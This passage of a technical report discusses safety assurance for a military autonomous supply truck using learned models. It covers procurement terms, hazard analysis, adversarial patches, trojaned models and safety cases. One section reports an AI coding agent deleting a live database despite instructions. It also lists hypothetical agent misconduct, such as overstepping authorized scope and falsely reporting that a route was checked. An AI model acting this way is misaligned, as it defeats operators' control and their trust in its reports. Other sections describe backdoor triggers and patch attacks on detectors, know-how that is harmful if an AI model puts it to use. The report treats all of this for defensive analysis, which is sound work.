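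Public accounts of these agreements mostly concern what the military may do with the models. The Pentagon's phrase, "lawful operational use", sets a legal limit but no error rate, test or duty to report failures. A program that uses one of these models should ask the contracting office for any assurance terms and not assume that the agreement includes them. A model may also arrive inside another company's product, as Anthropic's Claude did on classified networks through Palantir, according to Lawfare. The program then has to obtain evidence from its supplier's supplier.

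Lawfare also describes a draft contract clause for civilian agencies that would forbid AI systems from refusing to produce outputs or analyses because of the supplier's own policies. If the convoy model refuses to draft an urgent order to turn back, the hazard analysis should list the missing order as a failure. A program that counts on the model to refuse dangerous requests is relying on a safeguard that fine-tuning or a contract clause could remove.

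### Agents that act outside their authorized scope

A language model becomes an agent when software lets it take actions, such as sending messages or changing files. Analysts have a reason to list actions outside an agent's authorized scope as causal factors, even when the program bought the model only to write drafts, because disclosures in 2026 described commercial agents acting this way. In an earlier case, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that Replit's coding agent had deleted a live database after he had told it to make no changes.

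For the convoy model, the list might include:

- sending an order to the trucks before the officer approves it;
- changing the list of permitted roads that the wrapper uses to check orders;
- using another system's password to get information;
- reporting that it has checked a route when it has not.

The first two could be Catastrophic. Instructing the model not to do these things resembles a written procedure, which MIL-STD-882E ranks among the last measures to choose. The program can do better by giving the model no connection to the trucks, no passwords and no permission to change the road list. The officer would then send each approved order through separate software. These restrictions don't prevent false reports, because the model can produce one with text alone. To address those, the wrapper can run the route check itself instead of relying on the model's account of it.

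### When buying is the better choice

The truck's developers have 20,000 images of people, while the DINOv2 backbone was trained on 142 million images. No single vehicle program could easily collect and train on that many, and a network trained only on the developers' images would probably cope less well with unfamiliar backgrounds and light. Buying a pretrained model also saves months or years, which matters if crews are driving through attacks in the meantime. Wide use helps too, because outside researchers look for weaknesses in popular open models and publish what they find.

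Buying a commercial pretrained model saves less than the purchase price suggests. The Department of Defense notes that commercial products often look cheaper because nobody has yet done the standard development tasks, and the buyer has to pay for the evaluation. The case for buying is strong when the program can keep a fixed version, test the finished system in its own conditions, and protect people if the model fails. The contract should require notice of changes and reports of failures at other customers, and should let the program show test results to its safety reviewers. The January 2026 memorandum's 30-day goal for new models makes it harder to keep a fixed version.

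An open-weight backbone can meet these conditions without much help from its developer, because the program has the weights. A closed detector can meet them only if the vendor agrees to the terms. The hosted language model is the hardest to control, but the convoy program may not need it for the dangerous part of the work. Ordinary software could choose the road and departure time from approved lists, and the model could write only the surrounding text.

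## Deliberate manipulation as a safety or a security hazard

Suppose an enemy pastes a printed pattern on a roadside wall, a truck's network stops detecting people who stand near it, and the truck hits a villager. The enemy intended to fool the network, but nobody who built or operated the truck intended the death. The program has to decide whether such an event belongs in the hazard record or in its security staff's files.

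### What the definitions cover

The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* (2012) uses the words "unintentional" and "unplanned" to define a mishap and a hazard, but does not specify whose intention or plan counts. An enemy trap that works as planned against a truck is a mishap if only the intentions of the truck's builders and operators count, but not if the enemy's count too.

The Air Force Safety Center quotes another definition, from the Department's instruction on mishap reporting, under which harm to outsiders must be "caused by DoD activities". That condition helps to distinguish two cases. A missile strike that destroys the truck is entirely the enemy's act, and safety engineers have no reason to log it. But when the truck runs over a villager, the Department's own vehicle does the harm, under the control of software that the Department approved.

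### Altered scenes in physical trials

An attacker can manipulate a learned component by altering what its sensors receive, corrupting its training data, or planting a hidden trigger in the model. Altering the scene is easiest for an enemy in the field because it requires no access to the truck or its software.

*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) reports the trial most similar to the truck's hazard. A phone filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h toward a person with a sheet of paper. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank, but when the paper carried an adversarial pattern (one designed to mislead a network), it missed the person continuously for more than 2 seconds, from 4 meters away until contact. This was a simple test of one small detector, and the truck has to detect people from at least 8 meters,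 where a pattern of the same size fills less of the image.

*AdvTiles* (2026) reports that people wearing patterned clothing evaded detection more than 90 percent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. *UV-Attack* (2025) reports that its patterned clothing succeeded 80 to 84 percent of the time in a hallway, on a lawn and in a library. Its developers designed the pattern against the same detector they tested it on. An enemy could do the same if the truck used a published model, but less easily if the model were secret.

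A thermal camera might not avoid the problem. In *AdvDyn* (2026), patches on pedestrians in thermal road images cut a detector's average precision, a score that reflects both misses and false alarms, from 98 to 38 percent.

Researchers have also tested attacks on the kinds of images that military systems use. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, placed printed patterns on and around cars and filmed them from about 40 to 60 meters away. With a pattern on the roof, the detector's score for the presence of a car fell to between 20 and 34 percent of its normal value. Patterns around the car worked better than one on the roof in digital tests, but worse outdoors. A program that tests only edited images could therefore prepare for the wrong attack. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection*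 (2024) reports that patterns practical enough for a real vehicle are less effective than unrestricted ones.

For radar, *SRAW-Attack* (2026) tested eight classifiers on MSTAR, a public DARPA set of radar images of ten vehicle types. Five standard attacks succeeded in about 70 to 73 percent of cases on average. The attackers knew everything about each model and could edit the image files, so these figures show how fragile the classifiers are but do not predict how often an enemy would succeed in the field.

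### Corrupted data and hidden triggers

Someone who can alter training images or labels can train a network to give wrong answers. The most deceptive form of this attack is a hidden trigger, also called a trojan or backdoor. The network behaves normally until it receives a particular pattern, then gives the answer the attacker chose. If a supplier's employee had trained the truck's network to ignore anyone standing near a certain symbol, the network could pass all 2,995 staged encounters because none of them included the symbol.

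The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, studied this threat in its TrojAI program. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes two main ways to detect a trojan in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights. It is fast but works best on small models and when the analyst has other models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backward from the model to reconstruct the trigger. It takes much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the program's contests.

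A clean result from either method is limited evidence that a model has no trojan. In one TrojAI contest on language models, where every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time, the best detectors from four teams separated clean models from trojaned ones perfectly. When evaluators tried the same detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing. That comparison used only 12 models, and an earlier one on question-answering models found only a small drop in performance. But an unreliable trigger can still be useful to an enemy who can show it to a fleet of trucks every day.

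Removing a trojan without damaging the model is still unsolved. According to Reese and colleagues, existing methods reduce the threat but leave defenders unsure whether the model is clean. An acquisition program that finds a trojan in a purchased model should therefore replace the model if it can.

### Who should own the hazard

Nagy wrote in his 2022 paper for the Navy that adversarial machine learning "is not considered a system safety issue", although it affects confidence in the model. He did not explain the exclusion, but there are good reasons to leave it to security staff. They have the intelligence on enemies, much of it classified, and they are used to opponents who adapt. The standard also states that it is not intended to make safety staff responsible for hazards that belong to other disciplines. Where attacks are a concern, Nagy still wanted developers to show, with objective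 measurements, how they balance the quality of the training set against its vulnerability.

Under this arrangement, nobody may test the truck against a pattern on a wall. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from the Pentagon's chief AI office, describes how that could happen. Penetration testers, who try to break into a system, may look only for familiar software weaknesses. A safety board may confirm that a robot's mechanical parts are reliable without realizing that an altered image could make it move dangerously. Each group then approves its own part. The scenario is hypothetical, but the same thing could easily happen with the truck.

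A second position is that safety staff are responsible for the consequence whatever its cause. Kapusta and colleagues lean towards this view, since they treat adversarial threats as an external cause to consider when identifying risks. They also adapt the definitions in edition E. They say they replaced the list of harms with the word "harm", but their version also drops "unintentional" and "unplanned". Under their wording, the villager's death is plainly a mishap. Their framework is a proposal and does not amend the standard.

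Some cases have no attacker. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural" trojans by learning shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut, or it could cause the truck to fail on an ordinary day, and investigators might never know whether anyone had planted it. Friendly camouflage is another example. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) describes adversarial patterns as a possible capability for friendly forces as well as a threat, though it does not claim that its own patterns work on real clothing. If a unit wore such patterns to hide from enemy drones, its own supply truck might fail to detect the soldiers. Nobody would have intended harm, so even the narrowest reading of the standard would cover any resulting deaths.

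A joint analysis could cover both safety and security, as Mutuel proposes for Army aviation with System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Analysts could then find hazards that the protective measures create. Suppose the truck ignores any stop signal without a valid digital signature. This prevents an enemy from halting it by radio, but an expired key would disable the supervisor's stop button. A safety measure can also create a security hazard, since a truck that stops for anything shaped like a person is easy to ambush. Mutuel sensibly leaves attackers off her list of stakeholders, because the list is for people whose losses the analysis should prevent. Analysts can include attackers later, as a cause of unsafe commands.

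Safety staff should be responsible for the consequence, because being hit by the truck is equally fatal whether the cause was dust or a printed pattern. They can't assess the threat alone, but Mutuel's joint analysis gives them a practical way to work with the people who can.

### Why probability breaks down

Let a be the share of encounters that an enemy manipulates and s the share of those in which the manipulation succeeds. With the fault tree's ordinary miss rate of 0.001, the truck's overall miss rate is

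(1 − a) × 0.001 + a × s

If the enemy manipulates 1 percent of encounters and causes a miss in half of those, the overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.5, or about 0.006. This is six times the rate of 0.001 without manipulation.

| Encounters manipulated | Success rate | Miss rate per encounter | Expected misses in 50 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 1 percent | 50 percent | 0.006 | 0.3 |
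| 1 percent | 90 percent | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 10 percent | 50 percent | 0.051 | 2.5 |

If the lidar fails independently in 1 percent of encounters, the second row gives a lifetime probability of about 0.003 that the truck hits someone. That probability level is Occasional, so the risk is High. Without manipulation, the risk would be Serious.

The calculation is correct, but an enemy can deliberately create the cases that make up the 1 percent. An enemy who finds a pattern that works will use it more often, whereas the frequency of dust doesn't depend on how well the trucks handle it. The same pattern may work on every truck, since they all use the same model weights. The enemy can also wait for a dusty day, when the lidar is weak too, so the two failures would no longer be independent. A year of trip logs may show no attacks only because nobody has tried one yet.

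A program can avoid guessing *a* by giving the official who accepts the risk two risk estimates. The first comes from the fault tree without manipulation. The second assumes that an enemy has already fooled the network, just as analysts assume that software fails unless there is evidence to the contrary. In that case, the truck hits the person only if the lidar also fails, which has a 1 in 100 chance if the enemy has not interfered with it. Security staff can advise how likely an attack is in a particular region, and the official can forbid driving there.

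### How far defenses hold

The most common defense is adversarial training, in which the model is trained on manipulated examples. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports that this training reduced an attack's success rate on thermal images from 86 to 28 percent. When the attackers adapted their pattern to the retrained detector, the rate rose to 37 percent. The truck's program should ask for results against adapted attacks, because a real enemy would also adapt.

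*ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense for developers of overhead car detectors who have fewer than 1,000 training images. The original detector's confidence was 0.01 for a car with a printed pattern on it. Ordinary fine-tuning on local images raised this to 0.38 and the new defense raised it to 0.75, compared with more than 0.90 for cars without a pattern. The improvement is large, but it was measured on one kind of scene and as a confidence score rather than a miss rate.

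Defenses with mathematical guarantees are even less practical for the truck. Wang and colleagues note that one such defense for object detectors fails against several patches or a single large one. Another, randomized smoothing, combines the network's outputs on many noisy copies of an image and needs thousands of runs per image. At ten images a second, the truck's computer would have to run the network at least 10,000 times a second.

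Adversarial training can also make a network worse at its ordinary work, as it did in Dong and colleagues' tests, and Wang and colleagues cite accuracy losses of up to 20 percent on normal images. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff for radar images. Suppose a defense cuts the enemy's success rate from 50 to 20 percent but doubles the truck's ordinary miss rate to 0.002. The two designs miss equally many people when

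(1 − a) × 0.001 + 0.5a = (1 − a) × 0.002 + 0.2a

This puts a at about 0.0033, or one encounter in 300. If attacks are rarer than that, the defense causes more missed detections of people than it prevents. Lowering the speed or adding a second sensor doesn't have this drawback.

DARPA has funded two programs on these attacks. The first, GARD, developed defenses and released a public testbed, data sets and tools for evaluating them (DARPA, 2021). A DARPA official said the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and given some of its tools to the Pentagon's chief AI office (DefenseScoop, 2024). "State-of-the-art" only compares these defenses with others, but a safety engineer needs to know how often they fail. DARPA's own *GARD* page describes attacks as "proving increasingly strong against defensive countermeasures".

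The second program, SABER, is building a team to attack the military's own AI-enabled vehicles under realistic conditions. DARPA's *SABER* page states that these attacks "have not been practically demonstrated in operational settings" and that the operational security risks "remain largely unknown". Many adversarial patterns that work in a parking lot may fail because of mud, distance or movement, but no one yet knows how many.

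SABER is unusually relevant to the truck. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told SIGNAL Media in *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that rugged uncrewed vehicles navigating military terrain on their own are another "threat surface that needs to be explored". He also thinks past work has focused too much on the model and too little on sensors, data links and the rest of the system. The plan was to spend nine months on ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the ground vehicles have cameras and lidar, and the team must consider effects on multiple sensors. Such tests could show whether an enemy can defeat both of the truck's channels at once. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help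 defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* reported a $3.9 million SABER contract for BAE Systems. No results seem to be public yet.

### A shared hazard log and a handover to cyber authorization

Safety and security staff can share the work through the hazard tracking system that MIL-STD-882E already requires. They should record manipulation as a causal factor under the existing hazard, "truck does not brake in time for a person in its path", rather than in a separate security entry that safety reviewers may never read. Safety staff set the severity, which remains Catastrophic, and list the safeguards that remain if the network fails. Security staff assess who could carry out each kind of manipulation and what access they would need.

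The standard gives both the contractor and the government access to the log. Classified details of the threat should therefore stay in the security files, and the log should contain a reference number and a plain instruction, such as "assume that an enemy can defeat the camera".

Some remedies are security measures, which the program must hand over to the cyber authorization process. There, an official decides whether a system's security risk is low enough for it to operate.

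| Manipulation | Main remedy | Who shows that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Altered scene | Second sensor, lower speed | Safety staff, with security staff playing the enemy in staged encounters |
| Corrupted training data | Restricted access to images and labels, checks by a second team | Security staff for access, safety staff for the checks |
| Hidden trigger in a purchased model | Supplier evidence, a search for trojans, second sensor | Security staff for the search, safety staff for the sensor |
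| Replaced weights file | Digital signature that the truck checks at start-up | Security staff, through cyber authorization |

Safety staff have to remain responsible for hazards from a deliberately altered scene, such as a pattern pasted on a wall. Altering a scene this way doesn't require breaking into a computer, so cyber authorization may not include a test for it.

For each remedy it hands over, the program should send the authorizing official the hazard's number and severity, the security measure it relies on, and what the truck will do if that measure fails. The program should word this carefully because, as Kapusta and colleagues point out, cyber specialists talk about "threats" and "exploits" where safety engineers talk about "hazards" and "mishaps". The hazard entry stays open until the official returns evidence that the measure works. If the official instead lets the trucks run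 for six months without the signature check, safety staff must reassess the risk before the first truck leaves the depot.

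## Prescribed tasks compared with a safety case

The truck's program now has a fault tree, a coverage table, a record of 2,995 staged encounters and a hazard log that it shares with security staff. A reviewer can check these against a list of required tasks, as MIL-STD-882E's software tables encourage. The reviewer can also ask the program for a safety case, which is a written explanation of why these items, taken together, show that the truck is safe enough to use.

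Outside its software tables, MIL-STD-882 prescribes fairly little. LaRue and Ruiz (2025), in *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance*, note that it gives little guidance on which safety measures or analyses to use at each risk level. They propose taking both from ISO 26262, the automotive standard, although the two standards' risk levels do not match. Other engineers want fewer fixed tasks for learned components and more explanation of why those components are safe.

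### Claims, arguments, evidence and rebuttals

The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* uses a common definition, from Britain's Defence Standard 00-56, in which a safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The truck could therefore have a good safety case for driving in daylight and none for driving in snow.

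A claim is a statement that someone could dispute, such as "the network misses at most 1 in 1,000 people". The evidence for this claim is the log of 2,995 staged encounters without a miss. The argument is the reason the evidence supports the claim, in this case the zero-failure rule, which applies only if the encounters were independent and resembled real ones. A rebuttal is a reason to doubt the claim or the argument. For example, the volunteers may all have walked upright, while soldiers sometimes crawl. The program can answer the rebuttal with new tests, narrow the claim to upright people, or leave the doubt on record for the official who accepts the risk.

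Large safety cases contain hundreds of claims, so engineers often draw them as diagrams. In Goal Structuring Notation, the most widely used format, each claim is a box with lines to the smaller claims or evidence that support it. Assumptions and context have their own symbols. Dong and colleagues argue that claims about learned components need to be probabilistic, because nobody can honestly say that such a component never fails.

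### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a learned component during its development. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the method's six stages with a car that must detect stop signs.

1. **Scoping.** Engineers decide what the component must do for the whole system to be safe, without mentioning machine learning. They start from an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, perhaps based on a careful human driver, and work down to the camera. In the example, the detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the frames taken within 80 meters of it.
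2. **Requirements.** They translate this into quantities that developers can measure on a model, and state the rain, fog and glare in which the limits apply.
3. **Data.** Developers collect three sets of data: one for training, one for their own tests, and one for verification. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the developers have to remove signs that British roads do not have.
4. **Learning.** They train many candidate models, choose one, and log the reason for each decision.
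5. **Verification.** Other people test the chosen model on data that its developers have never seen, including deliberately difficult cases.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers repeat the tests on the hardware that the system will use, and plan how to monitor the model in service. The car's computer needs a lighter software library that stores the weights less precisely, which could change the results.

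Paterson and colleagues combine missed signs, false detections and wrong positions in a single score, which must be at least 0.90. The truck's program should set a separate limit for each type of error, because in a single score fewer false alarms could make up for more missed people. The program also still has to estimate the miss rate in use from the staged encounters, because the verification data contain extra difficult cases.

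AMLAS assumes that someone else has already found the hazards and set the right safety requirements, work that MIL-STD-882E covers well. For the truck, the top claim could be that the probability of striking a person is below 0.001 over a truck's life, on mapped roads without snow or thick dust. Each stage contributes a claim that supports the top claim.

| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Possible rebuttal |
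|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | A miss rate of 0.001 per encounter is low enough, given the lidar | Fault tree | Common causes may defeat the lidar too |
| Requirements | A braking request 8 meters from a person is early enough | Braking tests | The truck needs more room on wet gravel |
| Data | The images cover the people and conditions the truck will meet | Coverage table | Everyone lying down is next to an orange cone |
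| Learning | The developers had good reasons to choose this version | Development log | A version with another seed misses fewer people at dusk |
| Verification | The network meets its limit on new people and places | Staged encounters | Nobody crawled |
| Deployment | The network on the truck performs like the one in the tests | Repeat tests on the truck's chip | The tests used a cooler chip |

AMLAS supplies an argument pattern for each stage, with blanks for the details. These patterns save effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous. They also leave open how to define precise safety metrics and how to justify the data requirements. They report uses in health care, cars and aerospace, which show that teams can apply the method, but none included a comparison of failure rates with and without it.

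### A published case for a pedestrian detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* presents an AMLAS safety case for a component much like the truck's. A Swedish team, independent of AMLAS's developers, applied all six stages to an emergency brake in a driving simulator. The team considered only upright pedestrians in clear daytime weather, but the safety case was still large because AMLAS calls for 34 separate items of documentation and evidence.

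The team allowed the network to miss up to 7 percent of pedestrians within 50 meters, and in the developers' own tests it missed about 0.3 percent. But across all distances, 169 of its 191 misses came from 778 images of partly hidden pedestrians, who made up about half a percent of the test set. The network missed 22 percent of them. It still met its requirement because the limit applied to the average, and a reviewer who looked only at the top-level claims would not notice the problem.

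The team did publish the figures that show this, and also reported that an extra check for unfamiliar objects cut false alarms from 711 to 20 but added 21 misses. A program that received only a certificate of completed tests would not have known either fact.

### UL 4600 and the British defense documents

UL 4600 is an American standard for autonomous vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. The National Academies use it as an example of a standard based on safety cases, in which evidence and reasoning must support every claim. UL 4600 also prescribes some of what the safety case must cover. It sets no pass mark for a vehicle, but it contains long lists of topics that the safety case must address, some of which developers may not omit.

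Early issues of the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56 prescribed safety tasks in detail. Issue 3, in 2004, instead set goals and required contractors to argue that they had met them. Issue 4 also required contractors to look for counter-evidence, meaning facts that could undermine an argument the Ministry had already accepted. Issue 7 dates from 2017, and a program should check for a later issue before citing it.

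JSP 936 Part 1, the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), adds rules for every British defense project that includes AI. Version 1.1, from November 2024, is due for review within two years. The policy separates what projects "must" do from what they "should" do, and makes senior officers in each organization responsible for AI. The Ministry calls the policy "the aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Projects that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply.

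Part 2 contains the more practical guidance, but *Supporting Resources*, a page for a military AI ethics tool, says it is not available to the public. Using Part 1 for AI assurance also presents practical challenges, which are the subject of a June 2026 report by Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow listed on Pulse Augur.

### US proposals

In 2024, Lange and colleagues at the Naval Information Warfare Center Pacific combined AMLAS with the U.S. Navy's fourteen tasks to help commanders decide whether to use a learned component on a particular mission. A commander would use AMLAS to see where the argument holds and the tasks to judge how much confidence it deserves.

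If a commander wants to move the truck from a dry region to a snowy one, a list of finished tasks won't reveal the new risk, because every index 1 task is as complete as before. The safety case's claims explicitly exclude snow, so the commander can ask what extra data would support driving there, or what monitoring would make it acceptable. The proposal is a set of slides, and Lange and colleagues do not report trying it on a real system.

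Kapusta and colleagues proposed a broader framework in 2025. Their top claim is that a system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The work has three phases:

1. Before testing, developers write the claims, choose the kinds of evidence they need, and settle who will review and accept the case.
2. They test and improve the system, add the results to the case, and repeat this until the reviewers accept the top claim.
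3. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes.

Programs can reuse existing safety and security reports as evidence, which should reduce repeated testing. But Kapusta and colleagues set no limits on risk and assign no roles, leaving both to each organization. In their second phase, developers may eventually get a case accepted through persistence if they can keep resubmitting it. The truck's testers have already met a similar problem, because a network can eventually pass a repeated test by luck. The program should therefore keep every rejected version of the case and the reasons for rejecting it.

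### The case for each approach

Prescribed tasks are easier to buy than a safety case. A contract can list them, bidders can price the same work, and a program can compare suppliers line by line. Checking whether a task is complete also takes a small staff, such as the Pentagon's, less time than judging a 200-page argument. A contractor will find it harder to excuse a missing test than to defend a weak claim.

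Stakeholders in a German project on auditing AI raised similar concerns, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). The first was how to judge a safety case by objective criteria, since different auditors should ideally reach the same verdict. Auditors also need expertise in both safety and data science. Suppliers may be unwilling to reveal the inner parts of an argument, which would be a problem for the truck's program if it bought a closed detector.

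A safety case has an advantage over prescribed tasks when nobody yet knows which tasks work. Developers must say what each piece of evidence is for, which exposes tasks that have lost their purpose. For example, they would have to admit that executing every statement in tests supports no claim about detecting people, whereas with a task list they would have no reason to point this out. They can also spend their money on whatever reduces the risk most, instead of on tasks written for hand-coded software.

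### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case can go badly wrong, as it did in Britain. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refueling, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a very hot air duct. The Ministry of Defence, BAE Systems and the consultancy QinetiQ had finished a safety case for the Nimrod only the year before.

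Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer who investigated for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and about 30 percent unclassified, yet the other two organizations approved the work. Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. That assumption made preparing the case a "tickbox" exercise.

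He wanted organizations to call safety cases "risk cases", keep them short, and write them in-house so that the people who operated the aircraft would understand them. He did not recommend a return to prescribed tasks, and his findings also count against one, because a team that fills in an argument without thinking would probably fill in a task list the same way. The truck's program could make the same mistake by treating 2,995 successful encounters as proof that the remaining questions are a formality.

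### Bias and disagreement among reviewers

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for support for what one already believes. Peter Wason (1960) gave 29 students the numbers 2, 4, 6 and asked them to find the rule behind the sequence by proposing other sets of three. The rule was that the numbers increased. Many students guessed something narrower, such as "add two each time", and then tried only sets that fitted their guess. Only six got the rule right at the first attempt.

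Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite this bias because their authors try to show that a system is safe, whereas hazard analysts look for ways it could be dangerous. Her argument is plausible and fits the Nimrod case, but published experiments on how often the bias changes a verdict on a real safety case are hard to find.

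There is better evidence that authors make reasoning mistakes. William Greenwell and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), collected fallacies from real safety cases. Few studies measure how often independent reviewers agree on the same case, so the German stakeholders' concern remains unresolved. Some researchers hoped to reduce disagreement by quantifying confidence in a case, but a 2017 review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that these techniques can give implausible results.

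David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for their NASA study, *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (2017). Most of the support they found for safety cases came from experience and expert opinion.

### Whether prescribed tasks lower failure rates

The evidence for prescribed tasks is not much better. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a committee of the US National Research Council found little data linking development methods or certification to how dependable the software was. In 2003, Andy German of QinetiQ reported that a check of certified software from a military transport aircraft had found no clear difference in anomaly rates between Level A, the most demanding civil level, and Level B. Most anomalies were harmless, so this is weak evidence about accidents, but it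 counts against the value of the extra tasks at Level A.

Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes (2014) examined test coverage, which the Implementation Guide also prescribes. They generated 31,000 sets of tests for five Java programs and counted the planted faults that each set detected. Among sets with the same number of tests, those with higher coverage detected only slightly to moderately more faults.

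Airliner software has an excellent record under prescriptive rules, but nobody can say how much of that is due to the prescribed tasks and how much to redundant computers and experienced companies. In SRI's *assurance cases*, a guide to research on the subject, John Rushby describes a theory of how the tasks could help. He credits it to Povyakalo, Strigini and Bishop and considers it the best explanation of how assurance works. Put simply, the theory is that careful development gives reviewers some confidence that software contains no dangerous fault, and a period without failures then greatly increases that confidence.

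Let c be the probability that the truck's lidar stop has no fault, and let y be the probability that a faulty version would get through a test of n encounters. After a test without failures, the probability of getting through another n encounters is

[c + (1 − c)y²] / [c + (1 − c)y]

If c is 0.9, this is at least 0.97 for any y, compared with about 0.5 for an observer with no opinion beforehand. The prescribed tasks could therefore be very valuable for the lidar stop, which has only a few lines of code that may well be free of faults.

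They cannot do the same for the network. It missed 12 people in its test set, so c is zero. The formula reduces to y, which could be anything, so it gives no guarantee. This is a good reason to keep the full task list for the truck's hand-written software and to rely on measured miss rates and explicit arguments for the network.

### A combined approach for the truck

MIL-STD-882E leaves room for both. Its optional Task 301 calls for a safety assessment report, which the contract could require in the form of a short safety case. The program could then ask for the following:

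1. The contractor links every index 1 task to the claim that it supports. If a task supports no claim about the network, the contractor proposes a substitute for the program to approve.
2. The program sets a few minimum requirements that no argument can replace, such as the number of staged encounters and a test set that developers have never seen. If one is missing, the software's contribution to risk stays High, however persuasive the text.
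3. People outside the contractor's team write rebuttals. The safety case records each one with its answer, including those that nobody could answer.
4. Two reviewers judge the main claims separately before they discuss them. The program can also plant a few errors in a copy of the case and count how many the reviewers find.

Suppose the contractor has completed every task, and the network has passed all 2,995 encounters. One of the outside reviewers points out that the network missed nobody, so the test produced no evidence of what the lidar does when the network misses someone. The Serious rating depends on the lidar failing in no more than 2 percent of those cases. Someone working from a task list could easily overlook this gap, since the network and the lidar have each passed their own tests.

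The program can fill this gap by switching off the network's braking request and staging encounters in the conditions where the network's scores are lowest. If the lidar stops the truck 149 times in a row, the result supports the 2 percent limit at 95 percent confidence, provided those conditions resemble the ones in which the network misses people. Otherwise the program has to record the risk as High.

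## Accepting the remaining risk and controlling retraining

Once the truck's program has its tests and arguments, an official has to accept the remaining risk. The Department of Defense's engineering instruction, *DoDI 5000.88* (2020), sets who makes this decision according to the risk level.

| Risk level | Who accepts the risk | Must the user representative concur first? |
|---|---|---|
| High | Component acquisition executive, who heads a service's acquisition work, or the defense acquisition executive | Yes |
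| Serious | An official at the level of a program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programs | Yes |
| Medium or Low | Program manager | No |

The user representative speaks for the people who will work with or near the system. Under edition E, this person must be a peer of the official accepting the risk, so a junior officer can't provide the concurrence when an assistant secretary accepts it. In a joint program, the lead service accepts the risk.

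The truck's risk first has to be accepted before a volunteer steps in front of it, when nobody has an estimate of the miss rate. According to a 2012 briefing published by NDIA, one hazard may need several acceptances for different events, and each is valid only for a given configuration, way of operating and environment. Acceptance for staged encounters with a safety driver aboard therefore doesn't cover an uncrewed delivery.

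### Whether the acquisition reforms changed the offices

In November 2025, Secretary Hegseth announced that portfolio acquisition executives would replace program executive officers, and that authority would run directly from the program manager to the new executive (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). Section 1802 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act put the position into law (Holland & Knight, 2025). The Air Force redesignated its program executive officers on 4 July 2026.

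The risk rule still uses the old title for the office that accepts Serious risks. In early September 2026, *DoW Issuances*, the Department of War's list of its policies, showed no change to the engineering instruction since November 2020. The offices that accept High, Medium and Low risks therefore keep their names, and only the office for Serious risks is in doubt.

In the Air Force, the natural reading of "program executive officer" is now the portfolio acquisition executive. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* (2026) treats the two titles as synonymous in the service's guide to acquisition processes until policy changes. The Army's arrangement is less clear because it has both capability program executives and portfolio acquisition executives. In DVIDS's *Faster Decisions, Better Outcomes*, an Army official says larger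 design changes go up to both. An Army truck program should get written confirmation of which one accepts a Serious risk.

The reforms also worsen a conflict of interest. According to Air Force Times' *Pentagon wants ‘calculated’ risk culture in weapons buying revamp*, the new executives are meant to take calculated risks and deliver weapons quickly. An executive judged on delivery will also decide whether to accept Serious risks, while a High rating would send the decision to someone else. Program executive officers had a similar conflict, but the new executives have more power to change requirements and budgets. The user representative's concurrence is therefore an important check.

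### What weapon safety review boards do

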